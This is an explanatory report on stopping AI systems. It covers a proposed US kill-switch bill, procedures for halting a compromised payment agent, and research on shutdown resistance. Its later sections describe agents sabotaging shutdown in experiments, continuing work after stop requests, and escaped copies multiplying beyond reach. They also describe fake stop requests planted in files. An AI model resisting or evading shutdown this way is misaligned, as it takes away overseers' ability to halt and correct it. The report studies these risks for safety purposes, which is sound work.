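Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a shutdown power designed for AI. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. By early October, Congress had not passed this or any other bill that would create a federal system for stopping AI.

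Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require developers to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut the model down. Officials would not have direct control, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin with a limit on access. The company would then have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

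The secretary could act if unintended behaviour by an AI system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. The bill also lists earlier signs, such as a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Without these additional triggers, many orders would come too late. The signs could appear before any serious harm, which would let the secretary act earlier if someone noticed them and told the government. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) notes that the bill would require companies to report incidents.

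The bill's scope is a more serious problem. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The company would also have to offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still being tested and had not been released. An unreleased model seems unlikely to meet the conditions on users and revenue, so the bill might not have applied to part of the incident that prompted it.

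According to Nairametrics, Lieu argues that the bill is needed because companies have no legal obligation to keep a means of shutting down their systems, even as those systems start to carry out financial transactions and control transport. Moran says AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control it. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* lists several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

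Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right, because even if a company reported an attack at once and officials took only two hours to consult and issue an order, the order would come too late to stop harm that doubles every few minutes. The duty to maintain a switch could still help, because the company could use it without waiting for an order.

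Thierer also worries that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. That could happen, but even that minimum would be an improvement for any company that has no reliable way to shut its model down.

He also objects that officials would be more likely to misuse the power than to use it well. The Fable episode partly supports this fear, since the government forced a product off the market without publishing its evidence. However, it did so with a power meant for exports, when there was no law about stopping AI. The Kill Switch Act would at least require officials to identify one of the listed incidents and keep their order proportionate to it. If the bill were rejected, officials could keep using export controls.

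## What a halt ends and what it leaves running

An AI agent has no single off-switch. A company can turn off one server, but the strongest systems run across many machines, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes. An agent also consists of separate pieces of software. The model writes text, and a program called a harness connects it to files, accounts and tools and controls which actions the agent can take. Telling the model to stop therefore achieves little if the agent can still use its tools, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

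### An agent that has already sent payments

An opinion piece in Gulf News considers an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction.

A company's agent has to pay 300 suppliers $2,000 each, and a criminal has tricked it into using his bank accounts instead of theirs. The model writes all 300 payment instructions. The harness passes them to the company's payment system, which sends them to the bank in hourly batches. When staff discover the fraud at 10:20, the bank has already made 120 of the payments. Another 130 instructions are waiting in the payment system for the 11:00 batch, and the harness has 50 left to pass on.

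The model has already written every instruction, so stopping it prevents no payments, while stopping the harness prevents the last 50. But if the only record of what the harness sent is in its memory, stopping it also destroys the list that staff need for every later step, so the company should have been storing that record somewhere else.

Staff then revoke the agent's credentials, so that nobody can use them to send new instructions. Besides passwords, these may include digital keys, permissions that a user once granted the agent, and sessions that stay open after someone changes the password. Cutting the agent's network links closes off any access that staff have overlooked, but they should first check that they don't need the same links to reach the payment system.

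None of this affects the 130 payments in the queue. The payment system has accepted them and will send them using its own login to the bank, so someone has to cancel them there before 11:00.

| What staff have stopped before 11:00 | Payments that still go out | Total paid to the criminal |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 180 | $600,000 |
| The model and the harness | 130 | $500,000 |
| The model, the harness and the payment queue | None | $240,000 |

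In the timing condition, m (the factor by which harm grows after the halt) is 2.5 if staff stop only the model, and 1 if they also stop the harness and cancel the payment queue. The queue holds the most money and has a deadline, so someone in finance should start cancelling payments while an engineer is still dealing with the agent.

Staff also have to look for copies of the agent, helper agents it has started, and jobs it has scheduled. One such job might resend failed payments every night at midnight. If the payment system records a cancelled payment as a failure, the job will send the criminal $260,000. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest that a problem has ended while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

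Finally, staff try to reverse what the agent has done. The bank may be able to recall some of the 120 payments, but only if the criminal hasn't yet moved the money. Staff also have to correct the account numbers in the suppliers' records, or next month's payments will go to the criminal too.

Companies can make reversal easier before anything goes wrong. For example, an agent could move unwanted files to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which US security agencies helped to write, advises putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

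### Pulling the plug

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the advice that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that, besides stopping the agent's own process, operators may have to restrict its network access quickly and cut its connection to the infrastructure that runs its model.

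Some other NCSC advice makes those cuts easier. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as practical, so that any access staff miss ends by itself. It also recommends running the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Operators can then cut the connections between them without shutting everything down.

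These measures would isolate the purchasing agent within minutes, but they wouldn't cancel the 130 payments. To cancel them, the company has to know which outside systems accept the agent's instructions and how to withdraw an instruction from each.

A company can find out what a halt leaves running by practising one. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The organisation should also run the drill with agents that work as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what several can do together. Staff could let the purchasing agent submit a one-cent payment to a test account, then halt the agent and see whether the cent arrives.

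### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Perez compares agents with three older systems in which engineers have dealt with similar difficulties. An escalator can usually stop at once safely. A chemical plant has to shut down in order, because an abrupt stop can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent. On a railway, stopping one train affects others, so the people who control different parts of the network have to coordinate.

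The order in which a chemical plant shuts down depends on its chemistry. If a reaction produces heat, operators have to stop adding ingredients but keep the cooling pumps running. Cutting power to the whole plant would also stop the pumps, and the mixture already in the vessel could overheat. US workplace rules therefore require written emergency shutdown procedures that state when to shut down and assign the task to qualified operators.

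When an agent directs several helpers, halting only that agent may leave the helpers working on their last instructions. Trains have a similar problem, because if only the front carriages brake, those behind run into them. Perez notes that as early as 1893 Congress required railroads to fit continuous brakes, which let the driver slow the carriages as well as the engine.

The purchasing agent needs all three kinds of stop. Staff can stop the harness at once. They have to save the payment record before they destroy anything that holds it, and they need the bank's cooperation to get money back.

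Machine builders also distinguish stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column gives a possible equivalent of each for an agent.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to its moving parts goes off immediately | Kill the harness and cut its access at once |
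| 1 | The machine stops under control, using its own power, and then the power goes off | Finish or undo the current transaction, then revoke access |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | Pause the agent and leave its access in place |

A controlled stop can be faster than cutting the power immediately. A heavy saw blade may coast for some time after its motor loses power, but a powered motor can act as a brake. Similarly, an agent in the middle of moving money between two accounts may do less damage if it has another second to finish.

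The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, so the machine ends up without power. The same rule would suit an agent that may be compromised. Operators might let the agent finish a transaction, but only if something other than the agent decides what counts as finished. Otherwise the agent could use the extra time to do more harm.

### Chernobyl's emergency shutdown

A stop can also make the danger worse. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a test. The button sent control rods down into the reactor to absorb neutrons. Most of the rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. As the rods moved down, the graphite replaced water near the bottom of the core before the absorber got there, so the shutdown at first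 added reactivity there.

The rods needed almost 20 seconds to go all the way in, but within a few seconds a surge of power destroyed the reactor. Investigators have disagreed about how much of the surge the rods caused, because water in the core was turning to steam, which also added reactivity.

Reactors of this design had shut down safely many times. The flaw in the rods became dangerous because the operators had withdrawn nearly all of them and the reactor was unstable, running at low power. Engineers had seen the effect in 1983, during tests at a plant of the same type in Lithuania, but nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl.

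An AI company could make a similar mistake if it tested its halt only on an idle agent. An agent might be replacing the passwords on a thousand servers and not yet have saved the new ones where staff can find them. Halting it halfway would lock staff out of the servers whose passwords it had already changed, perhaps including servers they need for the rest of the shutdown. The company should test the halt at the worst moments it can think of, in a copy of the system where a failure does no harm.

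### When stopping is not safe

A system that has stopped without incident may not stay safe if its safety depends on something that is still running. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with one engine running to keep up the pressure in its air brakes. The engine caught fire, and firefighters shut it down and put out the flames. The air then slowly leaked from the brakes, and the few hand brakes the driver had set could not hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

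Some systems have no safe state of their own, because people depend on what they do. For example, an AI system might handle 90 emergency calls an hour and dispatch the ambulances. If it starts sending them to the wrong addresses, the ambulance service has to stop it, but patients will also die if nobody sends ambulances. The service can reach a safe state only by switching to another way of dispatching them.

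Suppose the service has kept enough trained staff to handle 60 calls an hour by hand. After two hours, 180 people will have called and 60 will still be waiting. The next caller will wait an hour, unless staff put the most urgent calls first. The service also needs to know where each ambulance is when it halts the system. If only the AI knows, staff will have to radio every crew before they can send anyone. A fallback therefore needs enough people, recent information and regular practice, all of which cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

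A fallback has to be independent of the system it replaces. A company that used Claude Fable 5 and kept Claude Mythos 5 in reserve would have lost both when Anthropic withdrew them in June 2026. Two agents from different developers could still fail together if they ran in the same data centre. Perez's proposals for when a stop fails therefore include fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

Even an agent that always obeyed a stop command would need a fallback. Benavoli and colleagues suggest designing agents to rank a stop command above every other goal, but, as Perez notes, they accept that this works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

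Avoiding this kind of dependence is much easier than escaping it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider alternatives, including dropping tasks that are hardly worth doing, before they give repetitive work to an agent.

### Pausing, and stopping only part

An emergency stop ends the process, but operators can often avoid one. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people should be able to change what an automated system does for a limited time, after which it resumes its work.

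His main example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of small children approaching can pause the car until they have passed. If she notices it is about to roll over tree roots, she can take the wheel for a moment, or tell the car to turn earlier this time. Each option takes more thought than the one before, but none requires her to park without the system.

The company with the purchasing agent could likewise hold payments to accounts whose details had recently changed and let the rest go through. It could then act on weaker evidence. Under the decision rule in the last section, if stopping all payments costs $25,000 and would prevent a loss of $100,000, the company should do it only if the chance of fraud is above 20%. If holding only the suspicious payments costs $1,000 and would prevent the same loss, a chance of about 1% is enough.

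But a partial stop requires a correct diagnosis. If the criminal controls the agent, he can find another way to use it while staff are watching the changed accounts. In Herrmann's design, the system resumes by itself after a set time or event, so that nobody can forget to switch it back on. That is convenient for a parking car but dangerous for a compromised agent, which should stay halted until someone has checked it. Herrmann intends intervention to be an exception and says that a system that needs it repeatedly should be reconfigured or replaced.

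At the other extreme, operators can stop far more than the agent. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November 2026 briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned policymakers that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. A network operator can block one address or many connections, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or all of them. Disconnecting all of them would also cut off any hospitals and banks that use the same data centre.

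Feldgoise and colleagues recommend the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will end the incident. To choose it, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them, and how to check that the action has worked. Blocking an address or account may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad shutdowns at once.

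Operators know least at the start of an incident, when stopping does the most good, so they may do better to stop too much at first and restore the harmless parts as they learn more. This works only if the broad stop is itself safe. A company can disconnect its purchasing department for an hour on a vague suspicion, but a hospital can't do that to its intensive care unit.

Restarting also needs a procedure. Gulf News advises businesses to check unfinished transactions, correct their records and look for scheduled work before they restart an agent, and to agree in advance on who can approve the restart.

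### Copies that the operator cannot reach

Everything so far assumes that someone controls the computers the agent runs on. Once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer can no longer turn off every copy. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, gave this as one reason to be realistic about kill switches in an interview covered by NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. Some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction, and she said some could run fully autonomously.

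Shutting down nearly all copies of an AI agent may not achieve much if the rest can multiply. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 copies of itself and the authorities shut down 99% of them. If the ten survivors double every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within a week. The authorities would have to find copies faster than the agent makes them, and the agent would probably learn where not to hide from how the first 990 were found.

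In early November, Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) covered a report warning that such agents could threaten national security. An agent would be especially hard to halt if it could earn money and rent computing from many companies under different names. Each company would see only an ordinary customer who paid on time, and would have no reason to suspect that closing the account mattered.

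Cutting the electricity is the obvious last resort. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that the authorities can identify. Even then, if the companies involved did not cooperate, the authorities' realistic option would be to go to court.

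The physical obstacles are just as serious. The authorities would first have to find the right building. Data centres also have backup generators and batteries, which can keep them running even if someone deliberately disconnects them from the grid. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Another proposal is to build the off-switch into the chips. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which Perez cites, describes AI chips that work only with a valid digital licence. Each chip would contain thousands of small, independent circuits that check the licence, so breaking just one would not unlock the chip. Cryptography would prevent forgery, and the chip would reject copies of used licences.

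If such licences expire and need frequent renewal, the authorities can stop a chip without finding it by refusing to renew its licence. The chip stops when its current licence runs out, so the length of the licence sets the response time. A rogue agent could keep running for up to seven days on a week-long licence, but for no more than an hour on an hour-long one. With hour-long licences, however, a fault at the licensing office could also halt every legitimate user within an hour.

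This approach could help with stolen weights, since a thief would still need licensed chips to run them. It would not stop the millions of AI chips already in use without the circuits, which could run existing models for years. The issuer would also need to know which licences to refuse. If an agent had rented its computing through an honest customer, identifying that customer would take the same investigation as finding the agent. Whoever controlled the licences would have power over a large part of the economy, which would make the office an attractive target for thieves and governments.

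If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, only drastic options would be left. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, assessed three of them. Governments could try to shut down the global internet. They could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area. Or they could release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer found that none could be relied on to work. The first two would also cut off the communications and electricity that people would need to survive the attempt, and the third would mean releasing another AI system that people might not be able to stop.

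## Systems that act against their own shutdown

An escaped AI is hard to shut down because nobody controls all the computers it might be running on. An AI system on its operator's own computers can also be hard to shut down if, unlike an escalator or a train, it acts to prevent the shutdown. Researchers have tried to work out when an AI system would do this and how to design one that wouldn't.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

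Suppose a company tells an agent to book 100 hotel rooms for a conference, and someone halts it after 60, leaving 40 unbooked. If the agent chooses whatever leads to the most bookings, and one of its options would prevent the halt, it has a reason to take that option even without a survival instinct. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and Russell adds that this is also true of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

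This reason can be strong or weak. For an agent that cares only about its task, trying to prevent a halt pays off if

chance of a halt × chance of preventing it × value lost to a halt > cost of trying

If a halt is 50% likely and would lose the agent 40 room bookings, and the agent has a 20% chance of preventing it, trying to prevent it saves four bookings on average. The attempt is worthwhile for the agent if it loses fewer bookings than that.

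Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument mathematically by considering what would be optimal under most of the goals an agent might have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three challenges to their work. First, Turner and colleagues argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but this does not show that agents will pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe. Second, feasible technical fixes might remove the problem. Third, a fact about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

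The last challenge is a good one, because developers do not pick goals at random. But it weakens predictions that rest on counting goals more than it weakens the simpler argument about unfinished tasks, since the agent that books hotel rooms has a reason to avoid being stopped even though its goal isn't random.

### What interruptions teach a learner

A system can also come to resist interruption without planning to. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe a robot that learns by trial and error and sometimes tries actions at random. A person occasionally stops it with a button, which cuts the trial short. If the robot happens to block access to the button, the trial runs longer and earns more reward, so the robot becomes more likely to do it again.

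In a simulated grid world, a trained agent earned 9,967 points when nobody interrupted it and 5,655 when a simulated human repeatedly interrupted it by pressing a button. This agent had finished learning, so it did not change its behavior to avoid the loss. An agent that was still learning could have recovered most of the difference by disabling the button.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example of a robot that learns a harmless but wrong behavior from being shut down. The robot works in a warehouse and gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it gets no reward. Its average reward for working outside falls to 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors.

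"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learning system as safely interruptible if repeated interruptions during learning do not permanently distort what it learns. In the long run, the system must choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In the paper's framework, an interruption temporarily forces the system to follow different instructions, so the system need not treat the interruption as part of its task.

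Whether a system has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods differ in one term:

Q-learning: estimate = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: estimate = reward + γ × value of the next action it actually takes

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. We can simplify the warehouse example by looking only one step ahead and ignoring γ. Once the robot is outside, its next action is either carrying a box, worth 1, or a forced shutdown, worth 0. Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best next action. Sarsa values it at 0.5, the average over the actions the robot actually takes. Sorting indoors is worth 0.6, so the robot goes outside under Q-learning and stays inside under Sarsa.

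Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change. When someone interrupts the agent, it updates its estimate using an action it would have chosen itself, instead of the one it was forced to take.

The proofs require the button to fail some of the time at first, because the robot must keep exploring and constant interruptions could prevent that. The button becomes fully reliable only in the limit. In the proof for an idealised agent that can learn in any predictable environment, the chance that a press works after t steps is 1 − 1/ln(t + 1), so the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. For Q-learning, designers can make failures much rarer, but the robot then explores less in the situations where people interrupt it. Riedl and Harrison object that designers can find a suitable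 schedule only by experiment.

The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other. This assumption excludes irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a database, which are among the harms that operators most need to prevent. A robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it also has no reason to leave its work in a safe state. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned interruptions, which the robot should prepare for, may need a completely different solution.

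Safe interruptibility is still a useful property for a system that learns while it operates. It provides less assurance about an agent built on a language model, which may have learned from its training text that a halt leaves work unfinished, even if nobody has ever halted it.

### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the system a reason to accept a halt. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, while switching off is worth 0. It can carry out the action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

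If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot therefore gains the following by deferring to her:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over what the robot believes. Suppose it believes the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Deferring is worth 8, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. The gain from deferring is 4, so a robot that cares about her interests will leave its off-switch alone. If it were certain the action was good, the gain would be zero.

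Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by letting a human decide whether to switch it off, provided the human always judges correctly. If the robot thinks its planned action could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by deferring. It treats the human's decision to switch it off as information that the action is a mistake.

The result depends on her ability to tell good actions from bad ones. Let c be the share of bad actions she stops and f the share of good actions she stops by mistake. Stopping every bad action would save 4 on average, and stopping every good one would forfeit 8, so

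gain = 4 × c − 8 × f

If she stops 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, the gain is 2.8. If she stops 30% of bad actions and 20% of good ones, the gain is −0.4, and the robot does better by bypassing her. If she approves everything without looking, the gain is zero. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, but every bad action goes ahead.

The game therefore assumes that the human can recognise a bad action from the robot's proposal, before the action has any effects. That is a stronger assumption than expecting people to notice harmful effects. False stops also matter in a new way, because they give a well-meaning robot its reason to bypass the human.

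Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes resist being switched off. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. The car's task of driving safely to school is already clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something is wrong. The worry is that a very capable system may come to see its operators the same way, and that it could be right about them on most questions but wrong on the most important one.

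Uncertainty also tends to shrink as the robot learns. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +10, the most it can gain by deferring is 0.2. The robot would then estimate that it does better with no human than with one who stops every bad action but also one good action in 40. Designers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* that a robot that is too unsure asks so often that it is not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents.

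A robot's uncertainty about human preferences is not always enough to make it leave its off switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's choices as signals from which the robot learns her preferences. In this model, when she reasons imperfectly, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the robot can learn about her preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch first, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

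### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever it is needed. Their definition of shutdown instructability requires the agent to ensure that she is vigilant and to shut down when she asks, along with any subagents it has created.

A vigilant human may also request shutdown when it isn't needed. That makes the condition more forgiving than the off-switch game, where too many unnecessary stops give the robot a reason to bypass her. But obeying shutdown requests isn't enough to meet the condition. If the agent hides a fault and she therefore never asks it to stop, she isn't vigilant, and the condition fails.

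Carey and Everitt identify a loophole in their condition. The agent can make itself so useful that stopping it would do serious damage, and a vigilant human then need not ask it to stop. An ambulance service with nobody left to dispatch by hand might have to keep a faulty system running, even if the system would shut down when told to. The condition also allows other kinds of manipulation, such as influencing the human's mood or the instructions she gives about anything except shutdown.

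### Preferences that leave the button alone

Some of the most general results come from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who studies agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. His first theorem, set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that they don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from its last choice.

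Under these conditions, an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen then. Operators want neither behavior. An agent that prefers the button pressed might misbehave in order to be shut down.

Designers could try to make an agent indifferent to being halted by compensating it for the reward it would lose. Suppose it expects 10 points for continuing to work and would get 10 points if someone halted it. If a job worth 11 points then arrives, the agent has a reason to prevent the halt, and if the job's value falls to 9, it has a reason to cause one. The compensation has to be exact in every situation, which Riedl and Harrison also consider hard to achieve.

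Thornley's later proposals would train agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Making one option slightly better would not create a preference, as it would if the agent valued the two equally. Similarly, someone who cannot choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after the pay in one rises slightly.

As Perez summarises them, Thornley's theorems also show that qualities that make an agent useful, including patience, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. The theorems do not show that the interference would succeed. A weak agent may be unable to influence the button, or the attempt may set back the agent's goals more than it advances them.

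Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would have an agent put obeying the stop command above everything else. On an ordinary scale of value, a penalty of 1,000,000 points for disobedience does not deter an agent whose task is worth 1,000,001. According to Perez, they prove that no finite penalty can express the rule that disobeying a stop is never permissible. The agent should instead check first whether each option obeys the stop command, and consider the task only to choose among options that do.

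This rule works well once a genuine command has arrived, but it is harder to apply to commands that might arrive later. If any increase in the chance of obeying outranks any amount of work, the agent may spend all its time checking for commands. Designers would have to limit the rule to commands the agent has received and verified, and would then need another way to stop the agent from blocking commands before they reach it.

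### Conitzer's safety valve

Conitzer describes a design in which shutdown is the system's main goal and useful work set by its developers is its second. The system runs in a deliberately weak sandbox (a restricted environment for running software), which sits inside another sandbox that is as strong as developers can make it. Between the two is a simple, reliable shutdown button. If the system is strong enough to reach the button, it shuts itself down. Otherwise, it does the useful work.

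Developers would create an easy way for the system to press the button using each dangerous capability. For example, if they fear that a system could gain unrestricted access to the internet, they could set up a web page that shuts the system down when anyone visits it. A system that gained such access would immediately visit the page.

The proposal's great advantage is that it does not rely on anyone noticing anything. The system does best by revealing how capable it is, whereas one with an ordinary goal may do best by hiding this. The proposal therefore addresses the treacherous turn, which operators cannot stop if they wait for visible harm.

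Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using the valve would never create a dangerous system, given four assumptions. Every dangerous capability must come with an easier route to the button. Capabilities must grow in steps small enough for developers to test a system that can reach the button before they build one that is dangerous. That system must press the button immediately. Developers must then stop building stronger systems.

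He calls these assumptions strong. Under the first, developers must foresee every capability that could cause harm instead of noticing the harm itself. A system that could only exchange text with people might still persuade them to act for it, so the developers would have to ensure that pressing the button was easier than persuading anyone. The third could fail if training had also taught the system to complete every task it is given, because the system might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the work. Users might also come to depend on a system that had not yet managed to reach the button, and then lose it when it did.

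The fourth assumption is the weakest, because developers have a commercial reason to make the button harder to reach and continue development. Perez observes that no engineer can guarantee that the assumption holds. An outside body could, if it had the power to forbid further development after a shutdown.

### What the experiments found

Several experiments have tested whether language models resist shutdown. Perez reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. They gave each model a task and started to shut it down before it finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that normally take priority.

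The models that Perez names from this experiment, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, date from 2025, and the situation was artificial. Chen and colleagues found a much lower rate of shutdown avoidance, about 16%, but across a range of realistic situations, whereas the 97% is the highest rate for any model in a test that gave models an opportunity to interfere. The two figures show that resistance is possible and depends heavily on the circumstances, but operators can't infer from either how often a deployed agent would resist.

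In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and recorded the model's next response. The records came from two collections of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Testing six kinds of request at ten positions in each record gave 63,000 trials. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

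Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout. Biyani and colleagues also tested the models without the signature check, and separately planted fake stop requests in files that the models read while working:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
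|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

*All results are from Terminal-Bench 2. The fake requests came without a signature check.*

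A model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for an impostor if it can't check who sent the request. Gemini rarely ignored real requests to stop, but it obeyed most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but also almost a quarter of the real ones. When Fable 5 could check for a signature, it obeyed every real request on Terminal-Bench. This is good evidence that some apparent resistance is reasonable suspicion, and that operators can reduce it by signing their commands.

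On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion does not explain all of the failures. Some models gave as their reason that the task took priority or that the work was nearly done. One model received a budget warning with an instruction to stop immediately, and tried to finish faster. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, but they fit the simple argument about unfinished tasks better than they fit a fear of shutdown.

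An operator can't rely on even a low failure rate when many agents are running. If a company tells 1,000 agents to stop and 0.3% carry on, three are still working. At Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench, 117 would be. When models failed to stop on the two software benchmarks, they usually issued another command instead of refusing, so the company would have to check what each agent did next rather than wait for refusals.

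These results do not show that newer models have stopped interfering with shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a chance to tamper with the shutdown mechanism, whereas Biyani and colleagues tested only how models respond to a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, not harmful goals that a model might have acquired in training.

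Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged how likely the transcripts were to be tests. Their average estimate was about 95% or more for the benchmark transcripts and 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% for a separate set of transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary work. In those results, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, complied every time.

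### Controls outside the system

An operator can also stop an agent without asking it, by halting the harness that carries out the model's commands or revoking the agent's credentials. Biyani and colleagues used this kind of control in their experiment, blocking the commands the models proposed so that even the models that ignored the request to stop did no further work.

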